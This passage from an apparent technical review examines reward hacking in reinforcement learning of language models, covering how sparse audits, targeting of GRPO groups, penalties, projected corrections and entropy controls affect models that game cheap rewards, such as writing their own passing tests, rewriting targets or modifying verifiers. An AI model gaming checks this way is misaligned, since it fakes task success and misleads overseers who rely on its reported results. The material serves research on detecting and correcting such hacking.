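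The way GRPO calculates advantages explains when the harm occurs. Once the model always follows the easier instruction, its rewards are 0.5 or 1 with partial credit and 0 or 1 without it. GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so the advantages are then the same under both schemes. The schemes can therefore differ only while the model is still learning the easier instruction. If the model rarely follows the harder one by the end of that period, there may be nothing left to reinforce. For example, if one response in 10,000 follows both instructions, about 86% of batches of 1,536 responses contain no such response, and every response in those batches earns 0.5.

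Unequal starting points do not always lead to this result. Shang and colleagues found two uneven pairs for which partial credit taught the model both instructions quickly. One pair asked for every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other asked for a response that started with a verb and counted from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7. The all-or-nothing reward worked for only one of these pairs. It often failed when the model almost never followed both instructions at the start. Partial credit stalled on a different pair that also included the verb instruction, so a developer can't identify the risk from the easier instruction alone.

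### Signs that a policy is settling

Moya and colleagues' earlier result was that training logs alone cannot show whether hacks exist. Similarly, an overseer who already knows that hacks exist cannot reliably tell from the logs alone which accepted answers are hacks. Suppose the correct answers in one world are the hacks in another. The logs again follow the same distribution in both, so any method that uses only the logs must judge a given accepted answer the same way in both worlds, and it will be wrong in one of them. Its error probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

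By the same argument, no fix based on the logs alone can be guaranteed to work, because an update that removes hacks in one world removes correct answers in the other. People can still sometimes detect a hack using outside knowledge. For example, someone who sees a model repeating its prompt can tell without an audit that it hasn't solved the problem.

The most direct sign is a cheap reward that keeps rising while the success rate in audits stays level or falls. Getting enough audits in time is difficult. Suppose the share of audited answers that turn out to be hacks rises from 10% to 30%. With 60 audits before the change and 60 after, a standard test would detect the rise about four times in five. At an audit rate of 1% and 256 answers per step, those 120 audits take 47 steps. In Egashira and colleagues' near-miss experiment, the false-positive rate was close to 1 by about step 50. An overseer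 in that position would need a higher audit rate at the start of training.

Some useful warning signs require no extra work per rollout. One is a fast increase in the share of groups whose answers all receive the same reward. This is a reason to audit, especially if the task should still be difficult for the model, but it doesn't prove hacking because genuine mastery has the same effect. Another sign is a phrase or format that spreads quickly through the accepted outputs. Auditing some outputs with it and some without gives an estimate of its conditional advantage. A negative estimate for a common phrase is a warning of collapse, while a positive one points to a plateau. If the reward has several parts, tracking each part separately would reveal a model that always follows one of two instructions and never the other, which an average of 0.5 would hide.

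A fall in hacking may not last. *Checking the Checkers* describes a *rebound* in settings where the policy can modify its own verifier. The policy's first attempts at hacking fail and become less frequent, but later attempts succeed. This happens most readily when honest answers rarely earn a reward.

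## Experiments that set sparse audits against a cheap reward

The experiments closest to rare expert audits come from Li et al. and Moya et al. Both teams took language models that had already learned to hack a cheap reward and audited only some of the outputs that the reward accepted. Audits stopped the hacking in both studies, but the outcome depended heavily on which outputs the researchers audited and how each audit changed the update.

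### Two coding tasks

Li and colleagues used two tasks. In LeetCode, the model solves programming problems and the cheap reward comes from running tests. The response can define its own test function, which the grader then runs, so a typical hack is a wrong solution with tests that it passes. In Countdown-Code, the number-combining task described earlier, the model can cheat by rewriting the target. Khalifa and colleagues introduced this task in *Countdown-Code* (2026) and found that the true reward levelled off in some models and fell in others at about the time that cheating began.

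A stricter automatic check replaced the expert. In LeetCode it ran the problem's real tests, and in Countdown-Code it compared the model's expression with the original numbers and target. The team trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown-Code, first without audits until about a quarter of each model's outputs were hacks, then for 40 more steps with audits, at 256 outputs per step.

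The audit budget was 33% of accepted outputs in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. In LeetCode, the cheap reward was 3.5 for an accepted output and 0.5 for an ordinary failure. A caught hack usually received −2.5, a 3-point penalty relative to an ordinary failure that matches the 3-point bonus for an accepted output. The table gives the LeetCode results over the last ten steps, with the range across three training runs, except for the no-audit condition, which had one run.

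| Accepted outputs audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks | Outputs that define their own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% | 98.3% |
| A third, single outputs at random | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% | 90.9–93.0% |
| A third, whole groups at random | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% | 83.7–94.5% |
| A third, groups with the fewest accepted outputs first | −2.5 | 0–0.2% | 0.1–0.4% |
| All | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% | 1.8–43.0% |
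| All | −2.5 | 0% | 0–0.1% |

Targeted auditing, which starts with the groups that have the fewest accepted outputs, removed nearly all hacking within about ten steps. It also needed about 1,350 audits per run, compared with about 2,600 for auditing random groups, because the number of accepted outputs falls as hacks disappear. On new problems, models trained with random group audits hacked in 49% to 62% of their answers, compared with 14.9% when the audits began. Models trained with targeted audits hacked in at most 0.3%.

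The models solved about the same share of the new LeetCode problems under both schemes, so the hacks had mostly replaced honest failures. In Countdown-Code, one run with random group audits ended with 50.1% hacks, compared with 0.1% for targeted audits, and its accuracy on new problems was 5.3 percentage points lower.

### Groups where an audit counts for more

GRPO compares each output with the others for the same prompt, so a hack gains most when few of the others are accepted. Suppose a group of 16 LeetCode outputs contains four hacks and 12 honest failures. Each hack has an advantage of +1.68 and each failure −0.56. If audits catch all four hacks and give them a reward of −2.5, each hack's advantage becomes −1.68 and each failure's becomes +0.56. In a group with 12 hacks and four failures, each hack's advantage is only +0.56, and reversing it for all of them takes 12 audits instead of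 four.

The order in which groups are audited can determine whether an update favours hacking. Suppose a batch has three groups with four hacks each and two groups with 12 hacks each, and all the other outputs are honest failures. Without audits, the hacks' advantages add up to +33.5. A budget of one third allows 12 audits. If all 12 go to the three groups with four hacks each, the total falls to −6.7, so the update discourages hacking. If each group instead has a one-in-three chance of being audited, the expected total is +11.2, so the update still favours hacking on average.

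Random audits fail in this example because the average update would be wrong even without noise. The penalty of −2.5 reverses the advantages of an audited group, but it is not scaled up to account for the unaudited groups. When all the accepted outputs are hacks, random group audits with this penalty discourage hacking only if they cover more than half of the groups. The poor results for random audits in the table are therefore not evidence against the inverse-probability correction, which Li and colleagues tested separately.

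Real groups also contain correct answers, which gave the targeted scheme a further advantage. During the first five steps, 55% to 63% of its audits caught a hack, compared with 44% to 46% of random group audits.

Correct answers can also reinforce a hack. A model that always defines its own tests sometimes writes a correct solution too, and an audit then confirms the full reward. Under random group audits, nearly all of the correct answers in the last ten steps defined their own tests. The habit had therefore become dominant even where it did no harm, and it would produce a hack whenever the solution was wrong.

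### Penalties and budgets

Auditing every accepted output did not reliably end hacking when a caught hack received its true reward of 0.5, the same as any other failure. The three runs still had 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% hacks in the last ten steps. If all the accepted outputs in a group are hacks, every output in the group gets the same reward, so the group contributes no update. Correct answers that define their own tests, however, continue to reinforce the habit of defining them.

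This is a problem for the inverse-probability correction, which on average matches full auditing with the true reward. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues ran the correction once with the true reward and once with a penalty of −0.8, which corresponds to −2.5 in LeetCode. Hacks made up 14.7% of late outputs in the first run and 0.8% in the second. An update that is correct on average may therefore be too weak to remove an established hack within 40 steps.

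Choosing which groups to audit did not make up for a weak penalty either. When the team audited the eight LeetCode groups with the fewest accepted outputs at each step and gave caught hacks a reward of 0.5, late hacking was 46.4%, slightly worse than the 42.5% from auditing eight random groups. With a reward of −2.5, the same selection rule reduced late hacking to 0.04%.

The targeted scheme also needed a minimum audit rate. With 20% of accepted outputs audited, the two LeetCode runs ended with 0.1% and 0.3% hacks. With 10% audited, the two runs ended with 40.2% and 45.0%, because the audited groups could not outweigh the rewards that unaudited hacks still received. In the example batch, the audited groups begin to outweigh those rewards at 10 audits out of 36 accepted outputs, or 28%. The actual threshold was lower, between 10% and 20%, because the real batches had a different mix of groups.

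The 10% budget worked when each audit counted for more. Li and colleagues multiplied the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1, a factor calculated from a separate set of prompts. Late hacking fell to 0.04%, with 456 audits over the whole run. An unbiased correction to the advantages also worked at this budget, with 540 audits and 0.8% late hacking. The unscaled scheme had failed even with 801 audits. It used more audits because the hacks it left alone increased the number of accepted outputs.

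A heavier penalty reduced hacking only temporarily. With a reward of −11.5 for a caught hack and a budget of 10%, hacking fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20 but rose again to 10.2% by steps 36 to 40. When the team continued training with a fresh optimiser, hacking reached 44.9% within ten steps. Dividing by the group's standard deviation partly explains the weak effect. In a fully audited group of hacks and failures, −11.5 and −2.5 give the same advantages, so the heavier penalty changes advantages only in groups that also contain correct answers.

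Another way to stop rewarding unaudited hacks is to leave unaudited groups out of the update. In one Countdown-Code run, this matched the targeted scheme's rates of hacking and correct answers during training. But the model's responses grew longer, and 34.4% of its responses to new problems contained no answer, almost always because they reached the length limit.

The team could often predict the outcome before training. For each scheme, they added up the hacks' expected advantages on about 1,000 prompts, using the policy at the start of the run. If the total was negative, they predicted that fewer than 2% of late outputs would be hacks; if it was positive, they predicted at least 10%. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which the team had recorded it in advance. In the other three, between 2% and 10% of late outputs were hacks.

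The size of the total was much less informative than its sign. One scheme that audited parts of groups had a more negative total than the targeted scheme throughout training, yet produced more hacking. The sign can also mispredict later hacking because the policy changes during training. For the continued run with the penalty of −11.5, the sign at the new starting point predicted less than 10% late hacking, but the actual rate was 40.5%. Li and colleagues did not compare the method with a simpler predictor, and calculating the total requires true labels for the test prompts.

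### Accuracy lost to noisy corrections

Unbiased corrections do not depend on finding the right groups. In Countdown-Code, two such corrections nearly eliminated hacking, but the models ended up less accurate than with targeted audits.

With the inverse-probability correction for single outputs, which used the penalty of −0.8 as its target and did not divide by the group's standard deviation, fewer than 1% of late outputs were hacks in all three runs. But accuracy on 1,000 new problems was 6.1, 11.8 and 7.3 percentage points lower than with the targeted scheme, which used about the same number of audits. The correction to whole groups' advantages reduced late hacking to between 0.4% and 2.2%, with the shortfall of 8.0 to 11.5 points described earlier.

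Four comparisons help to locate the cause:

- **Full auditing.** As noted earlier, full auditing came close to the targeted scheme's accuracy, so the average update is not to blame. It took about 5,000 audits per run instead of 1,400.
- **Normalisation.** The targeted scheme divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, while the single-output correction did not. In the two runs where the team also tested the targeted scheme on new problems without this division, its lead grew to 14.0 and 9.4 points.
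- **Unfinished answers.** The single-output correction left more answers cut off at the length limit, up to 13.9% in one run. Letting the model finish them made only 9 of 1,779 correct and hardly changed the gap.
- **Allocation of audits.** In one run, the group correction audited groups with few accepted outputs more often and adjusted the weights to stay unbiased. It recovered 6.8 points and finished 1.2 points below the targeted scheme. Choosing the audit probabilities took a further 5,250 labels outside the training budget.

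These comparisons make noise the most likely cause. In a Countdown-Code group with four hacks and four failures, each hack has an advantage of +0.94 without audits, and a full audit always changes it to −0.94. The group correction divides that change by the audit probability of 0.28, so each hack gets +0.94 in 72% of cases and −5.75 in the other 28%. The average is −0.94, as intended, but the standard deviation is 3.0.

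At an audit rate of 1%, the same formula would give +0.94 in 99% of cases and −186 in the rest. The average would again be −0.94, with a standard deviation of 18.6. If a budget of 28% produces enough noise to lower accuracy by about ten points, rare audits could lower it far more, although larger batches would average out some of the noise.

Li and colleagues have not identified which part of the randomness causes the harm. Gradient clipping is one possibility, since both tasks used it. When a rare, very large correction pushes the gradient over the limit, clipping shrinks the whole update, including the contribution from correct answers in the same batch.

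The single-output correction may also have reduced the variety of the model's outputs. With it, the model solved a smaller share of training problems at least once in eight attempts, 2.8 to 9.1 percentage points lower than with targeted audits. A narrower policy would produce this result, but so would one that was just less accurate.

The accuracy loss appeared only in Countdown-Code, in all three runs for both corrections. In LeetCode, the group correction did about as well as targeted audits on new problems. This is only weak evidence that noise is harmless there, because LeetCode accuracy barely changed even when hacking was widespread.

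### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues leave the cheap reward unchanged and use audits to calculate a separate correction that discourages hacks. Their method, *projected audit correction*, starts from two directions in parameter space: g, which raises the probability that the cheap reward accepts an output, and h, which raises the probability of a hack. They estimate g from the cheap rewards and h from the audits, weighting each caught hack by 1 divided by the audit probability.

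Simply moving against h could also make correct answers less likely, because correct answers and hacks share parameters. The method therefore removes the part of h that lies along g:

v = h − (g · h / |g|²) g

Moving against v leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, at least for small steps. If the cheap reward accepts every correct answer, the accepted outputs are the correct answers plus the hacks, so any fall in the probability of hacks comes with an equal rise in the probability of correct answers.

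For example, let g = (2, 0) and h = (1, 1), so that v = (0, 1). A small step of length s against v lowers the probability of a hack by s and raises the probability of a correct answer by s. A step of −s × (1, 1), directly against h, would lower the probability of a hack by 2s but leave the probability of a correct answer unchanged.

The correction must also outweigh the effect of the cheap reward. In this example, a step of s × (2, 0) along g raises the probability of a hack by 2s, so the step against v must be larger than 2s for the probability to fall overall. The paper's guarantee for a whole training run requires that the correction stay strong enough throughout, that the gradients be exact, and that the audits cover every hack the policy might produce.

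In the language-model experiment, the correction was always at least as long as the optimiser's ordinary step. This limits the damage from a single audit, because dividing by a small audit probability cannot make the step enormous. It also lets the correction update the model when every output in a batch earns the same cheap reward, which leaves GRPO without a learning signal. But the correction no longer matches the unbiased estimate, and a badly estimated direction still gets a full-length step.

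On the digit-replacement problem described earlier, auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs led to 95.2% correct answers, compared with 2.2% without audits. Each of the five runs used about 72 audits for 320 outputs. Auditing every accepted output took about 293 audits and led to 97.2% correct answers.

The projection mattered less than the audits. Moving directly against h gave 96.1% correctness with a quarter of the accepted outputs audited and 98.4% with all of them audited. The projection did make learning faster. Under full auditing, correctness after five of the 20 rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

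Li and colleagues had much less success with the method in Countdown-Code. The original version collapsed the policy within one step when they trained all of the model's parameters, whereas Moya and colleagues had trained only a small add-on. An adapted version ended with 64.8% hacks, more than random group audits with a fixed penalty. Removing the projection reduced that to 15.2%. The projection probably increased hacking by stopping the correction from directly opposing the cheap reward, which kept reinforcing hacks at every step. The 95.2% result shows that a modest number of audits can redirect a small model on a simple task, but the projection may not be responsible.

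### Conditions outside both studies

Both studies audited well over 1% of outputs. The successful LeetCode run with 456 audits checked 4.5% of its 10,240 outputs, and Moya and colleagues checked at least 22%.

The audits were also unusually informative, because hacks were already common when auditing began and both teams audited only accepted outputs. Restricting audits this way saves effort when the cheap reward's only fault is accepting bad outputs. But it would miss any good output that the cheap reward scores at zero, such as output B in the two-output example.

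Both studies used cheap automatic checks in place of experts and treated them as always right. Human experts sometimes disagree or make mistakes, and a correction that divides by a small audit rate magnifies each mistake. Experts also take time, so training may have changed the policy that wrote an output before their verdict arrives.

No run tested whether low entropy was itself the obstacle. The policy in the digit task still answered 30.5% of problems correctly when the audits began, and even the unaudited LeetCode run ended with 37% correct answers, so the models had good behaviour to reinforce. A direct test would give the same audits to two copies of a model that hack equally often but differ in entropy.

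### Correct rewards that arrive late

Li and colleagues' results hint that delaying audits leads to more hacking late in training. In the successful LeetCode runs with a 20% budget, audits began after step 80 of unaudited training, and under 1% of late outputs were hacks. In a separate pilot run with the same budget and targeting rule, audits began after step 120, and 31.3% of late outputs were still hacks. Only this one run started audits later, and Li and colleagues had designed it to compare two auditing schemes.

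The group calculation suggests that delay would matter because, as hacking spreads, more hacks fall into groups where the cheap reward accepts nearly everything. In LeetCode runs with the weaker penalty of 0.5, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 accepted outputs out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%. Each audit has less effect in such groups. If all 16 outputs are hacks, auditing every one has no effect, because they all receive the same penalty and every advantage stays at zero.

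Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested late correction after a much deeper collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems and rewarded it for its own confidence instead of for correct code. Within 100 steps, the average answer shrank from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer, depending on how they measured confidence. An entropy measure based on the sampled tokens' probabilities fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21, compared with 0.92 in a model trained on real test results.

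They then took checkpoints from several stages of one such run and trained each for 40 steps with GRPO on real test results. The earlier confidence training gave no significant benefit over starting afresh, and when the loss of diversity was extreme, GRPO could not restore meaningful exploration. These models received a correct reward for every output, far more help than sparse audits would give. But 40 steps may have been too few to recover, and the models had also stopped writing long chains of reasoning, so low entropy was not the only damage.

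*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that keeping entropy up early in training could leave a policy more responsive to later audits. Models trained with methods for maintaining entropy remained better able to learn when moved to a new environment. Adapting to a corrected reward in the old environment is a different task, because the policy must also abandon a habit that training has reinforced.

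## Entropy bonuses and other controls on entropy

Audits are most useful while the policy still produces the behaviour that should be corrected or reinforced. To preserve that behaviour, researchers can add an *entropy bonus* to the training objective, which rewards the policy for keeping its probability spread out. They also control entropy indirectly, by limiting how far an update can move a token's probability or by penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point.

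### The fixed point of a bonus

With a bonus of strength τ, training maximises

J_τ(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) + τ H(π)

The slope of this objective with respect to one output's probability is r(y) − τ log π(y) − τ. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another makes no difference, so the slope is the same for every output. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the solution is

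π(y) = exp(r(y)/τ) / Σ exp(r(y′)/τ)

Each output's probability is therefore proportional to exp(r/τ), and the odds between two outputs depend only on the difference in their rewards divided by τ.

In the earlier two-output example, the cheap reward is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. With an entropy bonus of τ = 0.2, the odds of A against B settle at exp(2.5), or about 12 to 1, so B keeps a probability of 7.6%. A 10,000-step run has roughly 100 audits. Without the bonus, an average of only 1.4 of them reach B, and 24% of runs have no audits of B. With the bonus, the average is about 8.5, which is above 7.6 because B is more common in the early steps, and only about one run in 5,000 has no audits of B.

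After the audits have shifted the policy towards B, the bonus still keeps some probability on A. The true rewards are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so the difference has the same size as in the proxy reward but the opposite sign. A therefore keeps 7.6%, which lowers the average true reward by 0.038. The policy also fluctuates around this point. Between audits of B, the proxy reward and the bonus together lower the logit gap in B's favour by about 0.007 per step. An audit of B, about once every 108 steps, raises it by about 0.76.

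A bonus also makes an established hack easier to correct. If the cheap reward is 1 for a hack and 0.5 for an honest answer, the honest answer keeps 7.6% of the probability at the same τ. The first caught hack moves the logit gap by about 0.75, compared with 0.0099 for a policy that has reached 99.9% hacks. However, 7.6% of outputs are still hacks after the correction while the bonus stays on.

Small changes in τ have large effects because τ appears in an exponent. B keeps 27% at τ = 0.5 but 0.67% at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.05, B's fixed point is 0.005%, far below the 0.2% it reaches after 10,000 steps without a bonus, so a bonus that weak would hardly change the run.

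### Thousands of alternatives

A language model has far more than two possible outputs. Suppose A has 10,000 alternatives, all with a proxy reward of 0, and only one is truly good. If A keeps half of the probability and the alternatives share the rest equally, each gets 0.005%. A hundred audits would then reach the good one 0.005 times on average. Getting one informative audit would take an average of 20,000 audits, or 2 million rollouts at an audit rate of 1%.

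A stronger bonus could at best double that figure, since even a uniform policy would give each output only 0.01%. It would also make the policy much worse, because A's probability falls from 96% at τ = 0.04 to half at τ = 0.054 and 5% at τ = 0.08. At τ = 0.2, which worked well with two outputs, A keeps 0.12% and nearly every rollout is one of the poor alternatives. This is a simple form of *entropy explosion*, in which the bonus overwhelms the reward and the outputs become close to random.

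The entropy bonus cannot favour the right alternative. Mei, Xiao and colleagues note that the exploration it encourages is "not sensitive to epistemic uncertainty", meaning uncertainty due to a lack of evidence. If an audit confirms that an alternative is bad, the inverse-probability correction is zero and the bonus supports that alternative as much as before. The bonus gives the same support to an alternative that no expert has seen.

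More exploration can also lead the policy to a reward hack it would never otherwise have found. The proxy reward then reinforces the hack every time it appears, while auditing 1% of outputs catches, on average, one instance in a hundred.

### Exact gradients and a fading bonus

Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove that a bonus speeds up training when the gradients are exact. Without one, the shortfall from the best reward eventually shrinks no faster than 1/t. With a constant bonus, the policy approaches its fixed point exponentially fast, although the fixed point itself is not the best policy. At each step, the distance between τ times the logits and the rewards, ignoring any constant added to all of them, shrinks by a factor of at least

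1 − τ η × (the lowest probability of any output)

where η is the learning rate. The bonus makes this possible because it keeps the lowest probability above zero.

That probability can be tiny when there are many outputs. Near the fixed point of the two-output example, with a separate logit for each output, the distance is guaranteed to halve at least every 460 steps. With 10,000 alternatives and A at 50%, the guaranteed halving time is about 2.6 million steps at the same learning rate. Actual convergence may be faster, but a guarantee of exponential convergence is weak for a policy with a very large number of outputs.

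Turning the bonus off partway through training is one way to remove the bias. The paper shows why this might help with an example of three outputs, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, trained without a bonus. When the policy started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it was close to the best output after 100 steps. When the first two probabilities were swapped, it moved towards the second output and took more than 7,000 steps to escape. A first stage with a bonus removes this dependence on the starting point, because its fixed point ranks the outputs by reward. Once the best output is the most likely, its probability never falls below one divided by the number of outputs in training without a bonus.

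The first stage can be long because its length grows as exp(1/τ), which, ignoring other factors, is about 150 at τ = 0.2 and 22,000 at τ = 0.1. Mei, Xiao and colleagues suggest ending the stage when the policy has nearly stopped changing, but this could be too soon if audits are sparse. At an audit rate of 0.1%, the two-output policy would be close to the cheap reward's fixed point after about 3,000 steps, and in roughly 73% of runs B would not yet have been audited.

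The other option is to weaken the bonus gradually. Mei, Xiao and colleagues study a strength of

τ_t = α Δ / log t

where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards, and α sets how slowly the bonus fades. They conjecture that in some cases the shortfall shrinks roughly as t^(−1/α), apart from a logarithmic factor, which beats the plain gradient if α is below 1. The proof is incomplete, because the lowest probability now tends to zero, and a developer would rarely know Δ.

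Fast convergence is also a drawback when audits are sparse. In the two-output example, the cheap reward's fixed point for B also shrinks as t^(−1/α). If the policy followed it exactly, α = 2 would give about 1.9 informative audits over 10,000 steps, and α = 1/2 would give about 0.01. So α = 1/2, which converges faster when the reward is correct, leaves almost no chance for audits to correct a wrong reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues leave noisy gradients to later work, so their theorems do not cover training with audits.

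### Bonuses in language-model training

Language-model experiments have mostly tested entropy controls with automatic checks that are reliable enough to serve as the true reward. These experiments show whether entropy controls help a policy learn from a good reward, but none of those described here combines an entropy control with rare audits.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a family of reasoning models on maths and coding problems with a rule-based reward. The entropy bonus is a coefficient times the next-token entropy, computed over the whole vocabulary at every position in the sampled answers. In preliminary runs, a coefficient of 0.005 prevented entropy collapse better than 0.001 and led to higher test scores.

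The same values failed later, when He and colleagues tried five coefficients on a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model. With a coefficient of 0.0001, entropy kept falling towards zero. With 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, it eventually rose sharply and the model broke down, sooner for larger coefficients. The choice of data also mattered. In two runs that used a coefficient of 0.001 and differed only in their set of maths problems, entropy fell steadily in one and rose steadily in the other.

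The fixed point may explain why a token-level bonus can make entropy explode yet fail to protect a disfavoured behaviour. Suppose each position has its own logits. With a coefficient of 0.005, the less favoured of two tokens keeps at least 7.6% of the probability only if their average advantages differ by no more than 0.0125. When GRPO normalises accept-or-reject rewards, the advantages of accepted and rejected answers in the same group differ by at least 2. So if one token decides whether the cheap reward accepts the answer, the bonus barely protects the losing token. But most tokens barely affect the reward, and at those positions even a small bonus can spread probability over many pointless alternatives.

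He et al. therefore adjust the coefficient during training. It starts at zero, and after each step it rises by 0.005 if entropy is below a target of 0.2 and falls by the same amount if entropy is above it. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target. The published rule lets the coefficient become negative during a long period above the target, so the software must add a floor at zero.

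The adaptive bonus kept the entropy of the 7-billion-parameter maths model mostly above 0.2 throughout training, while accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily. It also prevented collapse in a run with four updates per batch, but entropy became unstable. The coefficient can reach 0.01 after only two steps with entropy below the target, and 0.01 was the largest of the constant values that had made entropy explode. He et al. suspect that the bonus raises the probability of many unintended tokens, and they advise against using it with many updates per batch.

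Making only one update per batch was a simpler remedy. Even with no entropy control, entropy declined gradually instead of collapsing, and the same kind of model reached 69.2% on AIME 2024 after 2,700 steps, close to the released model's 70.2%. Raising the number of prompts per batch from 16 to 64, or the number of answers per prompt from 4 to 16, had little effect on entropy. When audits are sparse, larger batches still help because each update includes more audits.

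Developers can also raise the *sampling temperature*, which divides the logits before sampling. In an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, a temperature of 0.6 produced very low entropy, either from the start or within about 100 steps, and learning slowed and then stalled. A temperature of 1 led to lower accuracy early on but larger gains later. Temperature also affects what auditors see. If one token has a probability of 1% and another 99% at a temperature of 1, sampling at 0.6 reduces the rarer token's probability to about 0.05%, so audits of it become about 20 times rarer.

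### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Another common term in the objective penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is a strength β times the *KL divergence*, the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own outputs, where π₀ is the starting model. The same derivation as before gives the fixed point

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

This penalty does not cause an entropy explosion, since outputs that the starting model almost never produces stay rare unless the reward favours them. But it does little to help a good behaviour that was rare at the start. Suppose B starts at 0.1% and β = 0.2. B's fixed point is 0.008% under the proxy reward and only 1.2% under the true reward, so the penalty keeps B rare even after the audits have corrected its reward. If β is reduced to 0.055, B's fixed point rises to 90% under the true reward but falls to about one in nine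 million under the proxy reward.

He et al. saw a similar drawback in practice. They trained a model with a KL penalty (coefficient 0.001), then continued training both with and without it. With the penalty, the policy moved quickly back towards the starting model and accuracy on AIME 2024 hardly improved further, so they dropped the penalty when training their released models. A pull back towards the starting model could be useful if training has already taught the policy to hack and the starting model hacks less, but their experiment did not test that.

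### Wider clipping limits

*Clip-Higher*, a change introduced with DAPO, raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which gives rare rewarded tokens more room to grow.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates the change in entropy into a part due to the rewards and a part due to each clipping limit. When rewards are random and unrelated to the answers, the part due to rewards averages to zero, but the clipping parts remain. Under conditions that fit pretrained language models, which put most of their probability on a few tokens, clipping positive advantages lowers entropy and clipping negative ones raises it. A policy can therefore lose entropy even when rewards are random. The theory uses a simplified policy with a separate logit for every token in every context.

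The right limit is hard to choose in advance. In He and colleagues' runs with four updates per batch, upper limits of 1.25 and 1.265 prevented collapse and improved test scores. At 1.28, entropy rose sharply and the scores did not improve, although Jin and colleagues trained a usable model with the same limit.

Clipping can also weaken audits when training reuses each answer several times. A large correction from an audit may push the probabilities of an answer's tokens past the clipping limit on the first pass, so that later passes add nothing. Smaller updates from the proxy reward stay within the limit and take effect on every pass, so the average update favours the proxy reward. This does not happen with a single update per batch, because no token is clipped.

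### Controls on individual tokens

Cui and colleagues' analysis of entropy led them to target the few tokens that contribute most to its fall. Their methods score each sampled token by

(log π − average log π) × (A − average A)

where A is the advantage and the averages run over the tokens in the batch. *Clip-Cov* removes the updates of a small share of tokens whose scores fall in a chosen band. *KL-Cov* keeps the updates of the highest-scoring tokens but penalises these tokens for moving away from the policy that wrote the batch.

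The highest scores often belong to rare tokens in rejected answers. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.37 and the average advantage is zero. A token that the policy was certain to write, in an answer with an advantage of 1.5, scores only 0.56. A token with a probability of 5%, in an answer with an advantage of −1.5, scores 3.9. Yu and colleagues likewise found that large positive scores were concentrated in fewer tokens in failed answers than in successful ones. Protecting these tokens could help sparse audits, because a good behaviour that the proxy reward wrongly rejects may depend on them. However, the protection also covers rare tokens in answers that deserved rejection.

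With an audit rate of 1% and no normalisation, an audited answer's advantage may be close to 100 or −100, and many of its tokens will have very large positive scores. KL-Cov would then apply much of its penalty to the audit's correction instead of to ordinary updates. Clip-Cov would leave most of the correction unchanged if its band has an upper limit of, say, 5.

Jin and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per batch. They also tested their own method, which multiplies the updates of tokens with positive advantages by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 0, rises by 0.05 after each step with entropy at or above 0.2, and falls by 0.05 otherwise. The table's two maths columns show averages over five benchmarks, and its coding column shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

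| Entropy control | Final token entropy | Maths accuracy | Maths problems solved at least once in 64 | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.20 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% | 7.2% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
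| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| Less weight on positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 6.9% |

Every control raised entropy at least tenfold, but maths accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in either direction. All of them increased the share of maths problems that the model could solve at least once, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. This gain is the most relevant result when audits are rare, because it suggests that uncommon correct answers survived. The controls also reduced coding accuracy by more than a third.

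Reducing the weight on positive advantages changes the average effect of audits. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the audit rate is 1% and the baseline is zero. An uncaught hack then counts as +0.5 while a caught one still counts as −99, so hacks average −0.495 instead of 0. This penalizes hacks more than full expert grading would. An honest answer with a true reward of 1 also drops, to 0.5, so the gap between an honest answer and a hack hardly changes, going from 1 to 0.995.

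*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* compares several controls on the same model. Averaged over six maths benchmarks and two training runs, plain GRPO scored 44.2%, an entropy bonus 44.5%, KL-Cov 44.4%, Clip-Higher 44.7% and Clip-Cov 45.7%. The paper's own method, STEER, scored 48.6%. STEER estimates how much each token's update would change entropy and reduces the updates with the largest estimated changes, whether up or down, by up to 30%. On a 14-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov scored 41.2%, below GRPO's 42.9%, and STEER scored 45.2%.

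STEER would need modification for use with rare audits. It compares each token's estimated entropy change with the largest one in the batch, and that estimate is proportional to the advantage. One audited answer with an advantage near −99 could set a maximum so high that STEER left almost every other token at full weight. STEER would then provide almost no control over entropy in exactly those batches that contained an informative audit.

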